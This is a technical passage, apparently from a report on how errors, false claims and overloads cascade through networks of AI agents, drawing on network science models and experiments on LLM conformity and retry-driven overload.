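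Once an outbreak has started, it spreads much faster in a ring with shortcuts than in a plain ring. In the plain ring, neighbouring agents have most of their neighbours in common, so many messages go to agents that already hold the claim. The linear equation doesn't account for these wasted messages. Even if every message succeeded, the claim would advance by only five agents per round in each direction and take 100 rounds to cover 1,000 agents. A shortcut carries the claim to a distant part of the ring where no agent holds it yet, and it spreads from there too. With a tenth of the links moved to form shortcuts, the claim would reach the average agent in four to five rounds instead of 50.

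Watts and Strogatz (1998), in *Collective dynamics of 'small-world' networks*, simulated the spread of a disease. Each sick individual could infect its neighbours for one time step before becoming immune or dying. As they moved more links, the infectiousness needed to reach half the population fell rapidly. When the disease always passed on contact, the time to reach everyone fell almost exactly as path length did. Moving a few per cent of the links made the disease spread nearly as fast as in a random graph.

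They also noted that clustering stays nearly constant over this range, so the change is almost undetectable locally. A few links between otherwise separate teams of agents could have the same effect, and someone who inspected only the links within one team would not notice.

### Do repeated messages act independently?

The update equation assumes that each message has the same chance of success regardless of what the other neighbours say. If m neighbours repeat a claim, an agent would adopt it with probability 1 − (1 − β)^m, however many other neighbours it has. Several experiments on language models contradict this.

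In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) told a small model, Mistral 7B, how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post, and asked whether it would share the post too. When one of three accounts had shared it, the model shared a post about gun rights with probability 0.82 and the other three posts with probability at most 0.23. When two of ten had shared it, the probability was at most 0.01 for all four posts. If each message had acted independently, two sharers would have had more effect than one. The accounts that had not shared the post apparently made the model less likely to share it.

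The gun-rights post still spread almost by single contact where agents had few neighbours. In a random network with an average of two links per agent, it jumped from a seed of 1.6% of the agents to about 73%, while the other three posts made no such jump. So the same agents can follow different failure rules for different claims.

Agents can also become disproportionately more convinced as more peers repeat a claim. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) gave models a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston and said how many of ten peers had accepted it. The probability of adoption followed an S-shaped curve, with little effect from the first few peers and then a steep rise. It took three expert peers, or more than nine unreliable ones, for a plausible forecast to reach a one-half probability of adoption.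 Agents told to be credulous adopted claims from a single peer, and those told to be highly sceptical never adopted them. A single-contact model may be reasonable for the credulous agents, but it doesn't describe agents between these two extremes.

Peers who give the right answer also make a model less likely to adopt a wrong one. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested models with seven peers and varied how many of them were right. When none were, large models adopted the wrong answer 7.1% of the time. If the seven peers had acted independently, each would have had about a 1% chance of persuading the model, and two would have succeeded about 2.1% of the time. With two wrong peers and five right ones, the measured rate was 0.2%. Small and medium models barely changed until the right answers approached a majority, and then mostly abandoned the wrong one. The update equation has only a fixed δ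 for correction, so it leaves out the effect of neighbours who hold the correct answer.

There is less evidence that agents become more suspicious when many peers repeat a claim. Baumann and Starnini found that, for agents with many contacts, the probability of sharing sometimes dipped as more contacts shared, but these dips were small compared with the overall rise. Repetition over several rounds can instead make agents more likely to accept a claim. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which seven agents discussed a question about spiders and initially favoured the right answer by four to three. After repeated exposure to a weak but plausible explanation, they settled on the wrong answer. One agent went from 63% confidence in the right answer to 80% confidence in the wrong one.

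Most of the direct measurements come from small models, which may be easier to influence. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 13 models choose and recommend songs, with and without seeing how often earlier agents had recommended each one. Seeing these counts changed the choices of more capable models less. GPT-5's choices changed about as much as people's did in a similar but not identical experiment, while those of the small Gemma 3 4B changed more than eight times as much.

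The guarantee of safety still holds if m neighbours are never more than m times as persuasive as one, because the linear equation is then still an upper bound. Messages that are not independent stay within this limit, since the probability that at least one succeeds is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. An S-shaped response can exceed it. Suppose an agent in the complete graph of 26 adopts a claim with probability 1% when one neighbour holds it and 60% when five do. With δ = 0.3, a single seed meets the condition for dying out, since 25 × 0.01 = 0.25 is less than 0.3, and it usually does die out. But if five agents hold the claim at once, about 13 of the other 21 adopt it in the next round.

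### Exposure, rejection and correction

The single-contact model also treats reading a claim, believing it and repeating it as one event. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) separates these steps using four states. An unexposed agent has not received the claim. An exposed agent has received it but not repeated it. A spreading agent uses or repeats it as true, and a corrected agent rejects it and still has the evidence against it. The states depend on what agents write, so researchers can identify them from message logs without guessing what an agent believes.

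For a given agent, let s, e, x and c be the probabilities of the four states. They change over time as follows:

| State | Rate of change |
|---|---|
| Unexposed, s | −λs − vs + ωc |
| Exposed, e | λs − (σ + r)e |
| Spreading, x | σe − γx |
| Corrected, c | re + γx + vs − ωc |

Here λ is the rate at which spreading neighbours expose the agent to the claim. An exposed agent adopts the claim at rate σ or rejects it at rate r. A spreading agent accepts a correction at rate γ. An agent that has not yet seen the claim checks the facts at rate v. A corrected agent loses its correction at rate ω, for example when the evidence drops out of its context.

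We can find the growth condition by following one spreading agent. It spreads the claim for an average time of 1/γ and causes τ exposures per link in that time. A share ω/(v + ω) of its readers have no correction in place, and a share σ/(σ + r) of those exposed go on to spread the claim. If all agents and links are alike, the claim grows when

R = ω/(v + ω) × σ/(σ + r) × τ × ρ(A) > 1

If these factors differ, Niu and colleagues put them into a matrix with an entry for each pair of agents and take its spectral radius. The simpler condition still depends on the network only through ρ(A). *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010) had reported the same for a wide range of epidemic models, with each model's details reduced to a constant.

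The four-state model shows which kinds of correction can stop a claim from spreading widely. On the complete graph again, with τ at 0.05/0.3, or one sixth, R is 4.2 if every exposed agent adopts the claim and nobody checks in advance. If agents reject half the claims they receive before repeating them, R falls to 2.1. If half the agents also have the correct information in advance, R falls to 1.04, which is still just enough for growth. With rejection alone, agents would have to reject more than 76% of the claims they receive to bring R below 1.

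If no agents check the claim in advance, how long they remember a correction does not affect whether an outbreak can start. In that case v is zero, the first factor equals 1 for any positive ω, and ω drops out of the condition, because hardly any agent has a correction to forget yet. Memory matters later, when it determines how many corrected agents can adopt the claim again. It matters from the start only if agents check in advance, because a correction they soon forget protects few of them when the claim arrives.

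The condition also assumes that each new link adds exposure. If a sender instead divides a fixed number of messages among its neighbours, adding links does not raise R.

In a finite network, outbreaks can occur when R is below 1, and they become gradually more likely as R rises past 1. Niu and colleagues simulated 32 agents and counted an outbreak whenever at least seven of them spread the claim at some point. In one set of runs, going from 16 to 30 links per agent raised R from 0.64 to 1.20, but the share of runs with an outbreak rose from 4.6% to only 19.6%.

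They also tested six agents running on grok-4.3, a model from xAI, in a ring, a network with four links per agent and a complete graph. One agent started with a false answer. Each of the others had a private source for the right answer and saw reliability ratings for that source and for its peers' reports. The average number of neighbours that adopted the false answer directly from the first agent was 0.67 in the ring, 1.33 in the four-link network and 1.67 in the complete graph. The share of exposed neighbours that adopted it was one third in all three networks, so the increase came entirely from exposing more agents.

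This result matches the model's prediction, but the design of the test made it likely. In all 420 decisions, the agents followed the ratings they saw, and only two of the six private sources had a lower rating than the peers' reports. In the complete graph, the false answer reached every agent whose rating allowed it to spread, and no others adopted it. The test confirms that more links mean more exposure when agents follow a fixed rule, but it doesn't measure how readily they believe one another without such ratings.

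## Failures that need several failing neighbours

Many agents fail only after several of their neighbours have failed. An agent that takes a majority vote among its peers keeps the right answer until half of them are wrong. A reporting service that draws on nine data suppliers might keep running until two of them are down. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) gave the standard model of such failures. An agent fails when at least a fraction φ of its neighbours have failed, and it stays failed. The majority vote has φ = 0.5, and the reporting service has φ = 2/9, or about 0.22.

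Under Watts's rule, unlike under single contact, the effect of one failing neighbour depends on the state of all the others. The reporting service keeps running when the first of its nine suppliers stops, but fails when a second one does.

### Vulnerable and stable agents

If an agent has k neighbours, one failing neighbour is a fraction 1/k of them. That alone can make the agent fail only if 1/k is at least the threshold φ, so k must be at most 1/φ. Watts calls agents within this limit vulnerable and all others stable.

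When φ = 0.22, one failing neighbour is enough to make an agent fail only if the agent has 4 links or fewer, because 1/φ is about 4.5. One neighbour is 25% of the total for an agent with 4 links but only 20% for an agent with 5, which therefore needs two failing neighbours. A hub with 60 links needs 14, which is 0.22 × 60 = 13.2 rounded up.

In the star of 26 agents, each worker's only neighbour is the coordinator, so every worker is vulnerable and fails if the coordinator does. The coordinator has 25 links and fails only once six workers have failed, so a single failed worker does no further damage.

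### When one failure can spread through the network

Suppose one agent fails in a large random network with few triangles. At first, hardly any agent has more than one failing neighbour, so the failure can only pass through vulnerable agents. Let pₖ be the share of agents with k links and z the average number of links. A random link leads to an agent with k links with probability kpₖ/z. If that agent is vulnerable, it fails and exposes its k − 1 other neighbours. Each exposed agent therefore leads on average to B newly exposed agents, where

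B = (1/z) × ∑ k(k − 1)pₖ, summed over all k up to 1/φ

Watts's condition for a global cascade, one that reaches a sizeable share of even a very large network, is B > 1. If agents have different thresholds, each term in B is also multiplied by the share of k-link agents that are vulnerable.

For an Erdős–Rényi random graph with φ = 0.22, the sum stops at k = 4 and the formula becomes B = ze⁻ᶻ(1 + z + z²/2).

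| Average links per agent | B | Can a single seed cause a global cascade? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.49 | No |
| 1 | 0.92 | No |
| 2 | 1.35 | Yes |
| 3 | 1.27 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.95 | No |
| 6 | 0.37 | No |
| 10 | 0.03 | No |

Global cascades are possible when agents average between about 1.1 and 3.9 links, a range called the cascade window. Below it, the network consists of small separate pieces, so a failure cannot spread far. Above it, most agents have too many working neighbours for one failure to bring them down. At an average of ten links, only about 3% of agents are vulnerable, and they are rarely linked to one another.

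The window narrows as φ rises and disappears above φ = 0.25, because B then stays below 1 at every average degree. A large random network of majority voters is therefore safe from a single seed. The ring of 26 from earlier fails at φ = 0.5 because every agent has exactly two links, while a random graph with so few links on average also has many dead ends.

Inside the window, a cascade spreads beyond the vulnerable agents because, once many of them have failed, stable agents have several failing neighbours and start to fail too. In Watts's simulations of 10,000 agents, the cascades that took off covered almost the whole connected part of the network on average, even when the vulnerable agents made up only a small part of it. Just inside the window's upper edge, such cascades are very rare but nearly total, so the distribution of cascade sizes has two peaks.

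The condition is less reliable in small networks and when many agents fail at the start. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) reports global cascades in simulated finite networks well outside Watts's window. His calculation covers only failures that spread within one connected group of vulnerable agents, but in a finite network a failure can sometimes jump from one group to another. Many simultaneous failures can also tip stable agents directly. In Baumann and Starnini's Barabási–Albert networks of 1,000 agents, it took between 56 and 147 randomly chosen initial sharers, depending on the post, for a post to reach half the network.

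### Why hubs usually block these cascades

Under Watts's rule, a few failing neighbours rarely make a hub fail because they are a small fraction of all its neighbours. The agents that fail easily have few links, so they pass the failure to few others. When both networks average four links per agent and φ = 0.2, B is 1.14 in a Barabási–Albert network and 1.73 in an Erdős–Rényi graph. Half the agents in the Barabási–Albert network have only two links, so each of them exposes just one more agent when it fails.

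This protection depends on the hubs' thresholds. In *Compounding Vulnerability*, Cachero (2026) simulated a Barabási–Albert network of 2,000 agents with φ = 0.22, and an average of 0.28% of agents failed. The average rose to 96.5% when the best-connected tenth needed only one failing neighbour to fail, with the links unchanged. An agent that needs only one failing neighbour is therefore far more dangerous if it is a hub than if it has two links. Watts found the same contrast more generally, with networks becoming more prone to global cascades when thresholds varied more and less prone when the number of links per node varied more.

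The protection also depends on the direction of the links. Only the agents that a hub reads from count towards its threshold, and only the agents that read from the hub are exposed when it fails. A coordinator that takes instructions from one source and sends them to 60 workers has a single incoming link, so it is vulnerable at any φ. On Moltbook, Price and colleagues found that no account ranked in the top twenty for both giving and receiving attention, so we can't assume that the accounts with the most readers need several failing neighbours before they fail.

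Hubs do the most damage when they are themselves the seed, or when enough of their neighbours fail to tip them. A failing hub tips all its vulnerable neighbours at once and brings the others one step closer to failing. For a seed with k links, Watts gives the probability of a global cascade as

1 − (1 − S)ᵏ

where S is the share of the network in the largest connected group of vulnerable agents. The formula is the probability that at least one of the seed's neighbours belongs to this group. If S is 1%, a seed with 4 links starts a global cascade about 4% of the time and a seed with 60 links about 45% of the time.

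Simulations based on language models also suggest that hubs are dangerous once an attacker controls them. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used response patterns taken from four models to simulate 10,000 agents that met in pairs and tried to choose the same word. After the agents settled on one word, the researchers made some of them permanently use another and measured how many it took to switch the whole population in half the runs. In a network with large hubs, the median was 3% of agents when the researchers took over the hubs, 16% when they chose agents at random and 35% when they chose the agents with the fewest links. The result supports the general point about hubs but doesn't test Watts's formula, because these agents acted on their last five meetings, not on the share of their neighbours using each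 word.

### Why shortcuts can slow the spread

Watts's calculation assumes a network with few triangles, where an agent rarely has two failed neighbours early in a cascade. In a clustered network this happens often. In a ring where each agent is linked to its ten nearest neighbours and fails once two of them have failed, a single failure does not spread. But if two adjacent agents fail, the next four agents on each side are linked to both and fail in the following round. The failures then spread around the ring until every agent has failed.

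In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, Centola and Macy (2007) showed how shortcuts affect this kind of spread. Suppose each agent in a ring is linked to its four nearest neighbours and again fails when two of them have failed. If the agents are numbered in order and agents 1 and 2 have failed, agent 3 fails because it is linked to both. Agent 4 fails next because it is linked to agents 2 and 3.

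Suppose we had moved the link between agents 1 and 3 before the first failure, to connect agents 1 and 500 instead. Agent 500 has only one failing neighbour, and agent 3 has lost one of the two failing neighbours it needs in order to fail, so both keep working. The failure can now reach agent 3 only by going round the ring the other way, and a second break on that side would stop it completely.

The failure would need three shortcuts between the same two neighbourhoods to cross the ring. Two would make agent 500 fail, and the third would help agent 500 make one of its neighbours fail, after which the failure could spread locally. Centola and Macy call the number of links between two neighbourhoods the width of the bridge. If an agent needs *a* failing neighbours before it fails, the bridge must have at least *a*(*a* + 1)/2 links, which is 3 for *a* = 2 and 10 for *a* = 4. Random shortcuts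 rarely form such a bridge. Under the single-contact rule, one shortcut is enough to carry a failure to a distant part of the network, but here it provides only one of the failing neighbours an agent needs and may weaken the local spread.

Some networks can gain shortcuts without slowing the spread. In the ring with four links per agent, the bridge between adjacent neighbourhoods has only the three links it needs. With ten links per agent it has 15, so some can move without breaking the chain. Centola and Macy also simulated a grid of 40,000 agents with eight neighbours each, where an agent needed two failing neighbours to fail. Moving a few links didn't change the speed of the spread, moving somewhat more increased it, and moving more than about a tenth of the links stopped the spread almost entirely. In a clustered scale-free network, moving about one link in a thousand stopped it, because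 most agents had few links to spare.

*Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) concludes that shortcuts speed up the spread if agents occasionally fail with fewer failing neighbours than their threshold requires, because a single shortcut can then sometimes start a new outbreak far away. Centola and Macy had also tried random variation in agents' responses, but still found that shortcuts slowed and eventually stopped the spread. In their version, agents could also switch back by chance, which made it harder for an isolated failure to last. For AI agents, the effect of shortcuts may therefore depend on whether an agent that accepts an error by chance keeps it, for example by saving it to a permanent file.

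The one direct test with language models supports Centola and Macy. Banerjee and Moghaddas placed 30 agents running on a small Qwen model in a clustered ring and in a nearly random network with the same number of links. When a claim was near the boundary between spreading and dying out, an average of 67% of agents ended up believing it in the ring, compared with 43% in the random network. The difference was in the same direction but smaller with Mistral 7B. However, in a ring of 30 agents with about six links each, no agent is more than five steps from any other, so shortcuts could not shorten paths by much.

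### How to tell which rule agents follow

The most direct way to find out which rule agents follow is to tell an agent that m of its k neighbours have accepted a claim, and ask it many times whether it accepts the claim too, varying m and k separately. Besides single contact and Watts's rule, which requires a fixed fraction of neighbours to have failed, we should test a rule that requires a fixed number. Centola and Macy point out that working neighbours make an agent less likely to fail under a fixed fraction, but have no effect under a fixed number.

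| Rule | More failing neighbours (m), same k | More neighbours in total (k), same m |
|---|---|---|
| Single contact | Failure becomes steadily more likely | No effect |
| Fixed number | Agent fails once m reaches that number | No effect |
| Watts's fraction | Agent fails once m reaches φk | Agent becomes harder to tip |

Baumann and Starnini ran this test on Mistral 7B, with 200 queries for each combination of post, m and k. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share a post when 28% to 34% of them (about six or seven) had shared it, depending on the post. An agent with 152 contacts needed only 8% to 12% of them (about 12 to 18). If the threshold were a fixed fraction, the agent with 152 contacts would have needed more than 40, and if it were a fixed number, that agent would have needed only six or seven.

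Hubs running on this model are therefore harder to tip than other agents, but much less so than Watts's rule predicts. This may explain why the posts generally spread from smaller seeds in the Barabási–Albert network than in random graphs with a similar average degree. Watts found the opposite for single seeds.

Other experiments give mixed evidence about thresholds. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) found that the probability of changing an answer typically followed an S-shaped curve as peer pressure rose. *Do as We Do, not as You Think* (2025) varied how many of six peers agreed. In one of its tests, Llama3-70B's conformity rate was 32.6% when three agreed and 69.9% when all six did, with a sharp change between five and six. The sixth peer's agreement removes the only dissenter, so unanimity may matter more than the number of peers who agree. In another test, Qwen2-72B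 conformed less with six agreeing peers than with five.

Some results suggest that one source can be enough to spread a failure. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), one agent spreading fabricated claims convinced most of nine honest agents. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), models conformed about as much to a norm that a few people casually mentioned as to one that an executive ordered. However, that experiment varied the authority behind the norm, not the share of peers who followed it, so it is weak evidence against a threshold.

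Tests also need to distinguish repetition from agreement between peers. An agent that adopts a claim after three messages might need three independent sources, or it might have been persuaded by repetition. We can check by sending the claim three times from one peer and then once from each of three peers. If the agent adopts the claim only in the second case, it needs several sources, and a single shortcut link will not be enough to spread the claim to it, however many messages the link carries.

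In a running network, message logs can rule out a high threshold. If agents with 20 sources often accept an error when only one of them has repeated it, φ can't be much above 0.05 for that error. This works only if the logs are complete and the agents didn't each make the error on their own, as agents that share a model might. Tests on a star network can't distinguish single contact from Watts's rule, because each worker's only neighbour is the coordinator, whose failure can bring the worker down under either rule.

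### What the wrong rule does to a forecast

The choice of rule can change whether a failure is predicted to spread. The Barabási–Albert network of 1,000 agents with m = 5 has a spectral radius ρ(A) of at least 12. Under the single-contact rule, a claim grows if βρ(A) exceeds δ. With β = 0.05 and δ = 0.3, βρ(A) is at least 0.6, twice that threshold, so the claim grows. Under Watts's rule with φ = 0.22, an agent fails only when at least 22% of its neighbours have failed. Every agent in this network has at least five neighbours, so one failed neighbour is at most 20% of them, and a single failure does not spread, even from the biggest hub.

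Adding links also has opposite effects under the two rules. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) notes that, when all agents have about the same number of links, z, a single-contact outbreak spreads if β/δ is above 1/z, while a threshold cascade needs φ to be below 1/z. Going from 5 to 20 links per agent lowers both limits from 0.2 to 0.05. The extra links make it easier for a persuasive false claim to spread, but they protect agents that compare their sources and follow the majority.

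Even a threshold model can mispredict cascades if it uses one response curve for all agents. Baumann and Starnini averaged the measured responses over agents with different numbers of contacts, so that only the fraction of sharing contacts mattered. For three of the four posts, the averaged curve predicted large cascades from smaller seeds than were needed. For the gun-rights post in a sparse random network, it failed to predict a large cascade that occurred. The responses measured separately for each number of contacts predicted the outcomes well. This was largely to be expected, because the simulated agents saw only the post and the two counts and had no memory. Agents that remember earlier messages or check their sources would need to be tested under those conditions too.

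## Failures by overload or lost support

An agent can fail without accepting anyone's error. It may receive more work than it can handle, or a service it needs may stop.

Suppose four coordinators share incoming requests equally. Each carries 60 requests a second and has a capacity of 75. If one fails, the other three must handle all 240 requests a second, or 80 each, so they fail too. If there were ten coordinators with the same load and capacity, the other nine would survive one failure, because each would then carry about 67 requests a second.

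We can work out how much spare capacity a group of n equal hubs needs. Let each hub carry a load L and hold at most (1 + α)L, so that α is its spare capacity as a share of its normal load. In the example, α is 0.25. If one hub fails, the remaining n − 1 hubs share the total load nL. Each then carries nL/(n − 1), which is L/(n − 1) more than before. They all survive if

α ≥ 1/(n − 1)

Four hubs therefore need 33% spare capacity each and ten need 11%. Two hubs need 100%, since either one must be able to do all the work alone. If k hubs fail at once, the condition becomes α ≥ k/(n − k). Ten coordinators with 25% spare capacity can lose two at once but not three, because losing two already brings the other eight to their limit of 75 requests a second.

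A coordinator with room for 75 requests can fail at 80 instead of serving 75 and turning five away. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of its handbook on running large services, describes a similar failure in a group of servers that handles 1,000 requests per second. When another group fails, the first group's load rises to 1,200. Its servers run out of resources, crash or miss deadlines, and complete well under 1,000 requests per second.

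### Where the work goes

The condition above assumes that all surviving nodes share the extra load, in which case topology has no effect. Irsoy, Akoglu and Yagan (2026), in *TANGCO*, studied a rule under which a failed node's load is split equally among its working neighbours, and goes to all other working nodes only if no neighbour is working. Sandpile models, which researchers use mainly to study how large cascades get, also pass load to neighbours.

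This rule would bring down the ten coordinators if they formed a ring. The first failure gives each of its two neighbours 30 extra requests a second, which raises each one's load to 90, so both fail. Each of them has only one working neighbour left and passes on all 90 requests, which raises that neighbour's load to 150. All ten coordinators are down after five rounds. If every agent carries the same load L and has d neighbours, the first failure adds L/d to each neighbour's load, so the neighbours need α of at least 1/d to survive it.

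Hubs are more dangerous when loads are unequal. Suppose a hub carries 600 requests a second and has 20 neighbours that carry 20 each. If the hub fails, each neighbour receives 30 more, so to survive it needs spare capacity equal to 150% of its current load. If a neighbour with four links fails instead, the hub receives only five more requests a second, less than 1% of its load.

### Load on the shortest paths

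In many networks, traffic takes new routes when a node fails, so the node's work does not all move to its neighbours. *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (Motter and Lai, 2002) introduced the standard model of this. In each time step, every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path between them. A node's load, or betweenness, is the number of these paths that run through it, and its capacity is (1 + α) times its load in the intact network. When a node fails, traffic takes the shortest paths that remain. Any node whose load now exceeds its capacity also fails, and the calculation repeats until no more nodes fail.

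For example, in a ring of five agents, each agent carries the traffic of one pair, counting only traffic that passes through it on its way elsewhere. When one agent fails, the ring becomes a chain of four. The failed agent's neighbours are now at the ends and carry no through traffic, while the two agents in the middle, which were not its neighbours, carry the traffic of two pairs each. If α is below 1, both middle agents fail, and the agents at the ends can no longer reach each other. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) examines such overloads away from the initial failure in a version of the model where links carry the load.

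Motter and Lai simulated the failure of a single node, chosen at random or from those with the highest load. The damage in the table is the share of nodes that drop out of the largest connected group, including nodes that still work but have lost contact with it.

| Network | Random node fails | Most loaded node fails |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-free, about 5,000 nodes with 2 links on average | Little damage on average | Over 60% lost at α = 0.2, over 20% at α = 1 |
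| 5,000 nodes with exactly 3 links each | No cascade, even at α = 0.05 | No cascade, even at α = 0.05 |
| Internet, 6,474 nodes | Cascades rare above α = 0.05 | Over 20% lost for α up to 0.4 |
| Power grid of the western United States, 4,941 nodes | No large cascade | Over half lost, even at α = 1 |

The first two networks differ in their average number of links per node as well as in how unequal their loads are. To check that the difference in links wasn't the cause, Motter and Lai also tested a scale-free network with about 3.1 links per node. When a key node failed at α = 0.05, less than 10% of the network stayed connected, so the unequal loads seem to be what makes such networks fragile.

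As on Moltbook, counting links would have missed important hubs in the power grid. Its nodes have fairly similar numbers of links, but their loads are very unequal. Removing the most heavily loaded nodes caused a large cascade, but removing the nodes with the most links did not.

### Slowing down instead of failing

Overloaded nodes stop working permanently in Motter and Lai's model, but *A model for cascading failures in complex networks* (Crucitti, Latora and Marchiori, 2004) treats them as slowing down. If a node's load L exceeds its capacity C, the efficiency of all its links falls to C/L of its normal value. For example, if a coordinator can handle 75 requests a second and receives 80, its links would work at about 94% of their normal efficiency. Traffic then moves to faster routes if there are any, which may bring the node's load back below its capacity.

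They measured damage by the average efficiency of the best paths between all pairs of nodes. In networks of 2,000 nodes with an average of ten links per node, they looked for the spare capacity below which efficiency collapses. An Erdős–Rényi graph needed about 2% spare capacity to withstand the failure of a random node and 6% to withstand the failure of the most loaded node. A Barabási–Albert network needed about 10% for a random node and 30% for the most loaded one, though the latter figure ranged from 28% to 45% between networks.

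Hubs therefore remain a risk when overloaded nodes slow down instead of failing, but the damage can be smaller. In the western US grid, the failure of the most loaded node reduced efficiency by 30% when nodes had 10% spare capacity, and by 15% when they had 50%. Motter and Lai's version of the same grid lost more than half its nodes even with 100% spare capacity. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but a 15% loss of efficiency is clearly less severe than the network breaking into pieces.

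A rate-limited agent is closer to the slowdown model, because a limit on requests per minute delays its work without destroying it. *Modeling Cascading Failures in the North American Power Grid* also uses a slowdown model and notes that an overloaded node can work normally again once its load falls. In its simulations, efficiency settled after about 10 to 20 steps.

However, the model leaves out the queue. If each surviving coordinator receives 80 requests a second and completes 75, its queue grows by 300 requests a minute. After one minute a new request waits four seconds, and after half an hour it waits two minutes. If callers give up after two minutes, a small overload that lasts long enough affects them the same way as a crash.

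Whether an agent slows down or fails also depends on how it responds when a service refuses its request. In *HiveMind*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) ran 11 coding agents at once on a single access key for Anthropic's models. Three failed, two after a connection reset and one after a server error. Each had used about 45,000 tokens, the units of text that a model processes. In a follow-up test, the agents stopped at their first unrecoverable error and shared a simulated service limited to 50 requests a minute. All of them finished when five ran together, and all failed when ten did. When a program between the agents and the service retried refused requests and controlled traffic, the failure rate for ten agents fell to 10%.

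These failures were not a cascade, because the agents shared a limit and the failed ones passed no work to the others. A failed agent reduces the load on the service because it stops sending requests. It adds load only if something restarts its task. The replacement then has to repeat much of the work, so the total load rises above its level before the failure.

### How retries add load

Retrying a refused request can help an agent get through a brief interruption, but when many agents retry, they add load to an already overloaded service. Google's chapter gives the example of a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which come back a second later with the next 10,100. The server then receives 10,200 and rejects 200, and a second later it receives 10,300 and rejects 300.

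The same thing would happen to the three surviving coordinators. Each would receive 80 requests a second at first, and that rate would rise by 5 every second. After 16 seconds each would receive 160 requests a second, although the real demand would still be 80.

If callers give up after a fixed number of attempts, retries can multiply a service's load by at most that number. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, point out that calls arriving at 0.6 times a service's capacity become 2.4 times its capacity if each makes four attempts. If callers make r attempts, retries alone can overload a service whose normal load is above 1/r of its capacity. OpenAI's standard Python library retries twice by default, for three attempts in total, so the threshold is a third of capacity. Retries start only after something else makes calls fail or time out, but the overload can then continue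 after the original problem is gone.

Some of the load is work for callers that have already given up. Zhang and Wang put a real language-model server under heavy load and had it cancel each call as soon as the caller gave up. The server still spent 79% to 85% of its prompt processing on calls it later cancelled.

Retries multiply when several layers make them. Google's chapter describes three layers of software that each try a request up to four times, so one user action can cause 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts on a database. Requests could multiply in the same way if a coordinator reassigns failed tasks to workers that also retry their tools.

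In *ContinuityBench*, Pandey and Singh (2026) sent 100 simultaneous conversations to a backup model from another provider after their main model failed. The backup, a free version of Google's Gemini, accepted 15 requests a minute. Each rejected request was retried after exactly two seconds. At that rate, 100 conversations produce 3,000 requests a minute, 200 times the limit. The backup stayed unavailable, and the program that relayed the requests eventually crashed.

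Pandey and Singh report that longer, randomised waits between attempts solved the problem. But their successful runs used a different backup model, so those runs don't show that longer waits work against a limit of 15 requests a minute. At that limit, 100 requests would have taken almost seven minutes even with perfect scheduling. Pandey and Singh also work for a company with its own system for routing requests between models, and they discovered the failure while testing their own software.

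Two further effects are more specific to AI agents. First, slow service makes each agent's session last longer, so more sessions are open at once and compete for the same memory, as *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026) explains. If two sessions start every minute, 20 are open when each lasts ten minutes and 40 when each lasts twenty. Second, when an agent retries a failed task, the failed attempt stays in its context and makes another error more likely, according to *Why Retrying Fails* (2026). If an agent fails 20% of the time at first but 50% of the time after a failure, it needs 1.4 attempts on average, compared with 1.25 if its error rate stayed at 20%.

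### Random failure and targeted attack

In the simplest failure by lost support, an agent stops being useful because it has lost the nodes that connected it to the rest of the network.

To measure how well networks withstand the loss of nodes, Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, removed nodes from a scale-free network of 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. Removing 5% of the nodes at random left the average path between the others about the same length, but removing the 5% with the most links doubled it. The network broke into small fragments once they had removed about 18% of its nodes, starting with those that had the most links.

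Random failures do little damage to a scale-free network because most of its nodes have few links, and losing one rarely affects the paths between others. The rare hubs hold the network together, so an attacker who can identify them needs to remove far fewer nodes to do the same damage. The difference was even larger in the Internet of the time, where removing 2.5% of nodes at random had no effect on path length but removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it.

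Albert and colleagues removed many nodes without modeling any shift of load to those that remained. Motter and Lai showed that when load does shift, a single failure can cause a large cascade. Both results suggest that in a single network, losing particular hubs is a greater concern than random failures.

### When two networks need each other

That advice can fail when two networks depend on each other. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) studied two networks in which each node and its one partner in the other network need each other. A node works only if its partner works and the node belongs to the largest connected group in its own network. According to *A Survey of Interdependency Models for Critical Infrastructure Networks* (2017), the model was a response to the Italian blackout of 2003. Power stations needed a communication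 network for control, and the communication network needed power.

We can apply the model to six agents and six tools. Each agent needs the tool with the same number, and that tool needs the agent to keep it running, for example by renewing its access credentials. The agents form a chain in the order 1–2–3–4–5–6, and the tools form a chain in the order 1–3–6–2–5–4. Suppose agent 5 fails.

1. Agent 6 loses contact with the other agents, so only agents 1 to 4 still work.
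2. Tools 5 and 6 stop because their agents have stopped. This leaves tools 1 and 3 connected to each other, and tools 2 and 4 on their own, so these two stop as well.
3. Agents 2 and 4 stop because they have lost their tools. Agents 1 and 3 were connected only through agent 2, so no two agents can work together any more.

If the agents hadn't needed the tools, four of them would have carried on.

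For large random graphs, we can calculate when such a collapse happens. Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial failure, k the average number of links per node in each network, and x the share of nodes that still work at the end. A node has at least one link to the working group with probability 1 − e^(−kx). In a single network, a node belongs to that group if it survived and has such a link, so

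x = p(1 − e^(−kx))

With two networks, the node's partner needs such a link too, and the factor appears twice:

x = p(1 − e^(−kx))²

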